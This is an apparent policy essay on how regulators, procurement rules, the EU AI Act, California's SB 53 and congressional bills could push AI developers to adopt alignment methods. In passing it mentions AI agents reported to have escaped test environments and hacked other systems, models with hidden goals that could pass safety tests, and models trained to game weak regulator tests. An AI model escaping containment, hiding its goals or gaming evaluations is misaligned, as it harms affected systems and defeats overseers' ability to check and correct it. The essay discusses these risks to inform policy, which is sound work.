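A developer that has already paid for a safety method would be glad to see its rivals forced to match it, but one that wants to avoid the cost could have a reason not to try the method, or to keep quiet about a trial that went well. ARI partly addresses this problem by proposing government examiners, modeled on the staff who permanently supervise the largest American banks. They would inspect safety practices as well as finished models, so they could find out how a company had trained a model.

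The plan would apply only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations on a single model. ARI acknowledges that more efficient training may let powerful models fall below this limit, and wants the regulator to revise it.

### What government customers can ask for

Governments can also influence developers through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. According to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the budget office has 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then have 90 days to adopt procedures. On paper, a government can therefore add a condition on model behavior to its contracts within about seven months, which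 is faster than most laws can be passed.

Developers seem to care about these contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in August companies were proposing safety measures to the White House to keep receiving federal contracts. Members of Congress complained that the government's approach was improvised. The approach was also secret, so outside researchers could not know what the government wanted or whether their methods would help.

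A developer could meet a condition in a government contract by supplying a special version of its model and leaving the version for other customers unchanged. A contract that required evidence about how a model was trained would go further, but a company with many private customers might refuse it.

Kraprayoon suggests another kind of purchase to get technology across the valley of death, an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a set description. This works where the goal is clear, as in Kraprayoon's example of a secure data center for training large models. Such a promise would be much harder to write for alignment, because the contract would need a test that a model with hidden goals could not pass, and devising one is a large part of the research problem.

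### The EU's AI Act and the bills before Congress

The EU's AI Act already legally requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools that reflect the state of the art, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets certain criteria.

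The phrase "state of the art" gives public research a way to influence which tests developers use. Once someone has published a clearly better test, a developer will find it harder to defend using a worse one. The Act does not prescribe how to train a model, however, so it would encourage adoption of a better training method only indirectly, if the method helped a company pass the tests.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine the companies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such testing because it exempts research. If they are right,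 the Act is weakest during development, when developers would have to apply most alignment methods.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. The maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue. The law could also discourage specific promises, because a developer can avoid a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, although they do not attribute this to the law.

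Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main feature | Possible effect on alignment methods |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Developers choose their methods, but risk having a dangerous model blocked |
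| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A method becomes valuable if it helps a model get approved |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions that harm others | Evaluators can see how a company trains its models, and accidents cost the company more |

In the invented example of the $10 billion accident, a developer liable for all of the damage would save an average of $100 million a year by using the safer training method, so the $40 million cost would be worth paying. In practice, however, victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns. A developer might also buy insurance, and might then have less reason to use the safer method unless the insurer knew enough about alignment to charge less for a safer model.

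The MONITOR Act comes closest to the authority that William Perry used to get stealth aircraft into the Air Force. But Perry could order a service to build something and could find the money for it, while a regulator that approves releases can only block them. The regulator would also have to judge whether a model is safe enough, and if its tests were poor, developers would have a reason to train models to pass them.

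Better ways of checking what happens inside a company would strengthen several of these levers. IFP wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund research on verification technology, and CAISI to develop and deploy it with industry. It proposes, for example, a data center built so that others can verify how it is used. If such technology worked for training runs, a regulator could confirm that a developer had used a required method instead of relying on the developer's word.

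None of this is likely to happen soon. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Even if Congress passed it in December 2026, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in mid-2028. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could be doing all of their companies' AI research by 2028. The methods developers need to adopt by then may be ones that no current program is funding.
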